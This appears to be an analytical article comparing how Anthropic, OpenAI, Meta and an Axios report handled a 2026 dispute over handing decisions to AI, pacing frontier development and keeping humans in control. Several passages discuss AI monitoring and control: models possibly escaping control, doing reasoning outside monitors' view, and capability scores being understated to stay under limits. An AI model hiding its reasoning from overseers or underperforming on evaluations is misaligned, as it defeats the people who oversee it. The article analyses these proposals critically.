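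The next day Wang posted a list of what Meta had done. It had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the White House accord, and Mark Zuckerberg had called on every lab, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers instead of making AI improve itself. Wang gave no figure for Meta's own computing power in the post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quoted at length. Zuckerberg's proposal would also suit Meta, which has billions of customers and is trying to catch up in research.

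### The Axios report and its unnamed sources

Axios then tied these remarks to Anthropic on 25 November. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, but acknowledged that the critics had not named Anthropic.

The main evidence came from unnamed people "familiar with internal discussions". They said a consensus had developed "among some employees" that humanity would hand over authority and in many cases should. "Some employees" could mean ten people or a thousand. The claim also combines a forecast with a recommendation, although someone can expect a handover and dread it. Dean Ball, who now works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, made this distinction in the same article. He said that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles,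 but that only some of the people who expected it thought it would be good. Ball spoke under his own name, but he works for a competitor of Anthropic and was describing a wider group than its staff.

There are good reasons to protect employees who could lose their jobs for talking, but Mills could have said whether her sources worked at Anthropic or a rival, without identifying anyone. A rival's employee might have heard about Anthropic's internal discussions second-hand and would have an interest in making them sound sinister.

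The rest of the evidence was public, so readers can compare it with the distinction Amodei drew in his reply between letting AI perform tasks and letting it govern people.

| Evidence | Context given by Axios | Task or government? |
|---|---|---|
| "We really want to turn it over" to AI (February 2026) | "Life-critical, safety-critical cases", once society has had time to adapt | Task |
| AI systems "will be the leaders" (November 2024) | Research groups, where a professor now supervises graduate students | Task |
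| Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy (February 2026) | Only if adversaries deploy them first | Unclear |
| AI might distribute resources by what it thinks "makes sense to reward in humans" (2024 essay) | One possible future economy, with rewards perhaps derived from human values | Closer to government |
| "Utopia ruled by god in a box" (product slide, several years old) | Came out in a lawsuit; no author named | Government, if meant seriously |

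The second remark quickly lost its context. In Axios, Amodei said that AI systems "will be the PIs, will be the leaders". A PI, or principal investigator, is the scientist who runs a research group. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times, began the quotation only at "will be the leaders" and continued with AI systems "ordering humans" around. Omitting "PIs" made a forecast about laboratories sound like one about society.

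Mills also reported that Amodei sees "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions than AI would. Her article was fairer than its headline about surrendering free will.

### What Amodei denied, and what he left unexplained

Amodei replied on X the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the idea to old arguments for autocracy. He said AI might drive cars, design drugs or write software with little supervision, but political decisions should stay with legitimate democratic processes.

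This answers most of the report. Critics can also use it to judge whether a new Anthropic product performs a task or makes a decision that belongs to voters. A product can do both. An AI system that decides which hospital patients get a scarce treatment is performing a task, but it is also making a choice that many people would want elected officials to control.

The main gap in Amodei's defence is the passage about rewards, which concerns distributing an economy's resources, a task much closer to governing than to driving a car. According to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, he cited "Machines of Loving Grace", the essay that contains the passage, in his own defence. Agence France-Presse reported that he did not address his earlier remarks. He could have said that the passage was speculation, or that he had changed his mind. Instead he wrote that nobody who had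 read his work carefully could reasonably reach Axios's conclusion, though a careful reader could at least have asked him about that passage.

Amodei then accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up story. But CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reported that he also said Anthropic automates tasks in much the same way as its rivals. If so, a customer comparing their products would have little reason to trust Anthropic more. His accusation also does not cover steps outside the products, such as OpenAI's pause in training in September or Meta's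 delay of Muse.

He was also vague about recursive self-improvement. He said "we may want limits" on it and that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models entirely by itself, but he didn't say how much independence would be too much. Anthropic had already told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Five days later Amodei was much more specific.

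### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law on the most advanced AI:

- Developers would assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Every developer would admit embedded evaluators.
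- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capability, and the authorities could stop training or deployment that fell short.

A company that followed the rules would still be liable if it carelessly caused harm, and states could pass stricter laws, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

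Amodei also described what Anthropic was already doing. Besides delaying its next large training run until January, it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He could fairly say that waiting hurts a company more when it acts alone, but a critic should ask what evaluators can learn in two weeks.

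Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that Anthropic alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough for training to start. The delay also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. These are serious problems, and the embedded evaluators are the obvious remedy. METR could inspect the schedule and say publicly whether the delay was real.

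The same blog pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting technical progress, so the releases didn't break a promise, but they do show that a reader who took "slow down" to mean fewer products had misunderstood his offer.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei had also asked for a law, but he and Casar disagreed over whether to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control", as Casar wanted to do, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Amodei thinks developers can build such systems safely if they take enough care, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently,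 we would stop". He didn't say what would change his belief. Anthropic had likewise promised in 2023 to sound the alarm without saying what would lead it to do so.

Zvi complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. The complaint is fair, since the whole case for building and regulating at the same time depends on that claim.

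#### OpenAI's limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control ...".

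Altman and Brockman argued that a system far beyond human understanding might escape human control even if developers had aligned it perfectly, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. This argument was the best material for a debate that either company published that autumn. Amodei's proposals are mostly about building capable systems carefully, while OpenAI now said that care might not be enough above a certain level of capability.

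OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that always gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. OpenAI published its own scores over time even though they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

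Perplexity is easy to compare if everyone uses the same text, but it doesn't directly show whether a model can break into a network or hide what it is doing. Developers are normally tempted to cheat to make their models look more capable, but a developer close to a limit would be tempted to make its model look less capable. An outsider would therefore have to run the test.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's May 2023 proposal, which included international inspectors, was clearer about enforcement, even though Altman and Brockman now describe the danger as much closer.

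They did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. At DealBook, Brockman had explained why monitoring is getting harder. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes out, but more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

### How the answers compare

The table covers each organisation's main statements from September to the end of November.

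| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the critic's claim fairly | Partly: overlooked what the 2023 letter proposed | Rarely: attacked a loss of "all agency" that Amodei had not proposed | No: named nobody who held the "lazy" view | Partly: the article was fairer than its headline |
| Answers the claim | Mostly, except on the passage about rewards | Partly: accepted evaluators, but left out who would enforce limits | Partly: cited past conduct, but not what Meta would change | Printed Anthropic's reply |
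| Makes checkable commitments or claims | Yes, where METR can look | Partly: published scores and announced evaluators | Hardly: a call to redirect computing power, without a figure | Old remarks, yes; unnamed sources, no |
| Discloses interests | Partly: Amodei admitted that leading the field also speeds it up | Partly: said that caution had cost it competitively | Hardly: stressed its own good record | No: didn't say whether sources worked for rivals |
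| Lets the critic reply | On X, and through METR's publications | On X | On X | Yes: reported the denial at length |

Anthropic does best on commitments mainly because of the terms it gave METR, and the usefulness of those terms doesn't depend on how well Amodei writes. Axios does best on the right of reply, which is routine for a news organisation but rare for a developer. OpenAI and Meta could improve most easily by quoting the person they disagree with. If Altman had named Amodei and quoted the passage about rewards, Amodei would have had to explain or withdraw it.

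### What outsiders could check by early December

| Promise or proposal | Who can check it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | METR, which can publish without approval, subject to limited cuts | Six METR employees inside the company |
| OpenAI: embedded evaluators | METR and Apollo Research, if their terms allow them to publish | Teams announced on 16 November |
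| Anthropic: no large training run before January | METR, if it sees the schedule | Delay announced; January still to come |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | METR, if it sees how staff use new models | Trial announced |
| OpenAI: perplexity scores | Anyone can read them; testing them requires the model and the text | Scores published |
| Meta: most computing power for customers | Meta, unless it publishes the split | Zuckerberg has called for it |

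If METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, it could reduce the ignorance that Altman described at DealBook. It couldn't pass one company's secrets to the other, but it could say publicly whether both meet the same standard. It would need enough staff to do both jobs well, and it would have to be willing to criticise companies that can each choose not to invite it back.

The executives all say they believe in human control, so an interviewer could ask better questions about their unfinished promises. The interviewer could ask Amodei whether METR has seen the original training schedule and is allowed to publish what it found. Altman could name the person or agency that would stop OpenAI at the first limit. Wang could say how much of Meta's computing power went to serving customers last month, and how much went to building the next model.
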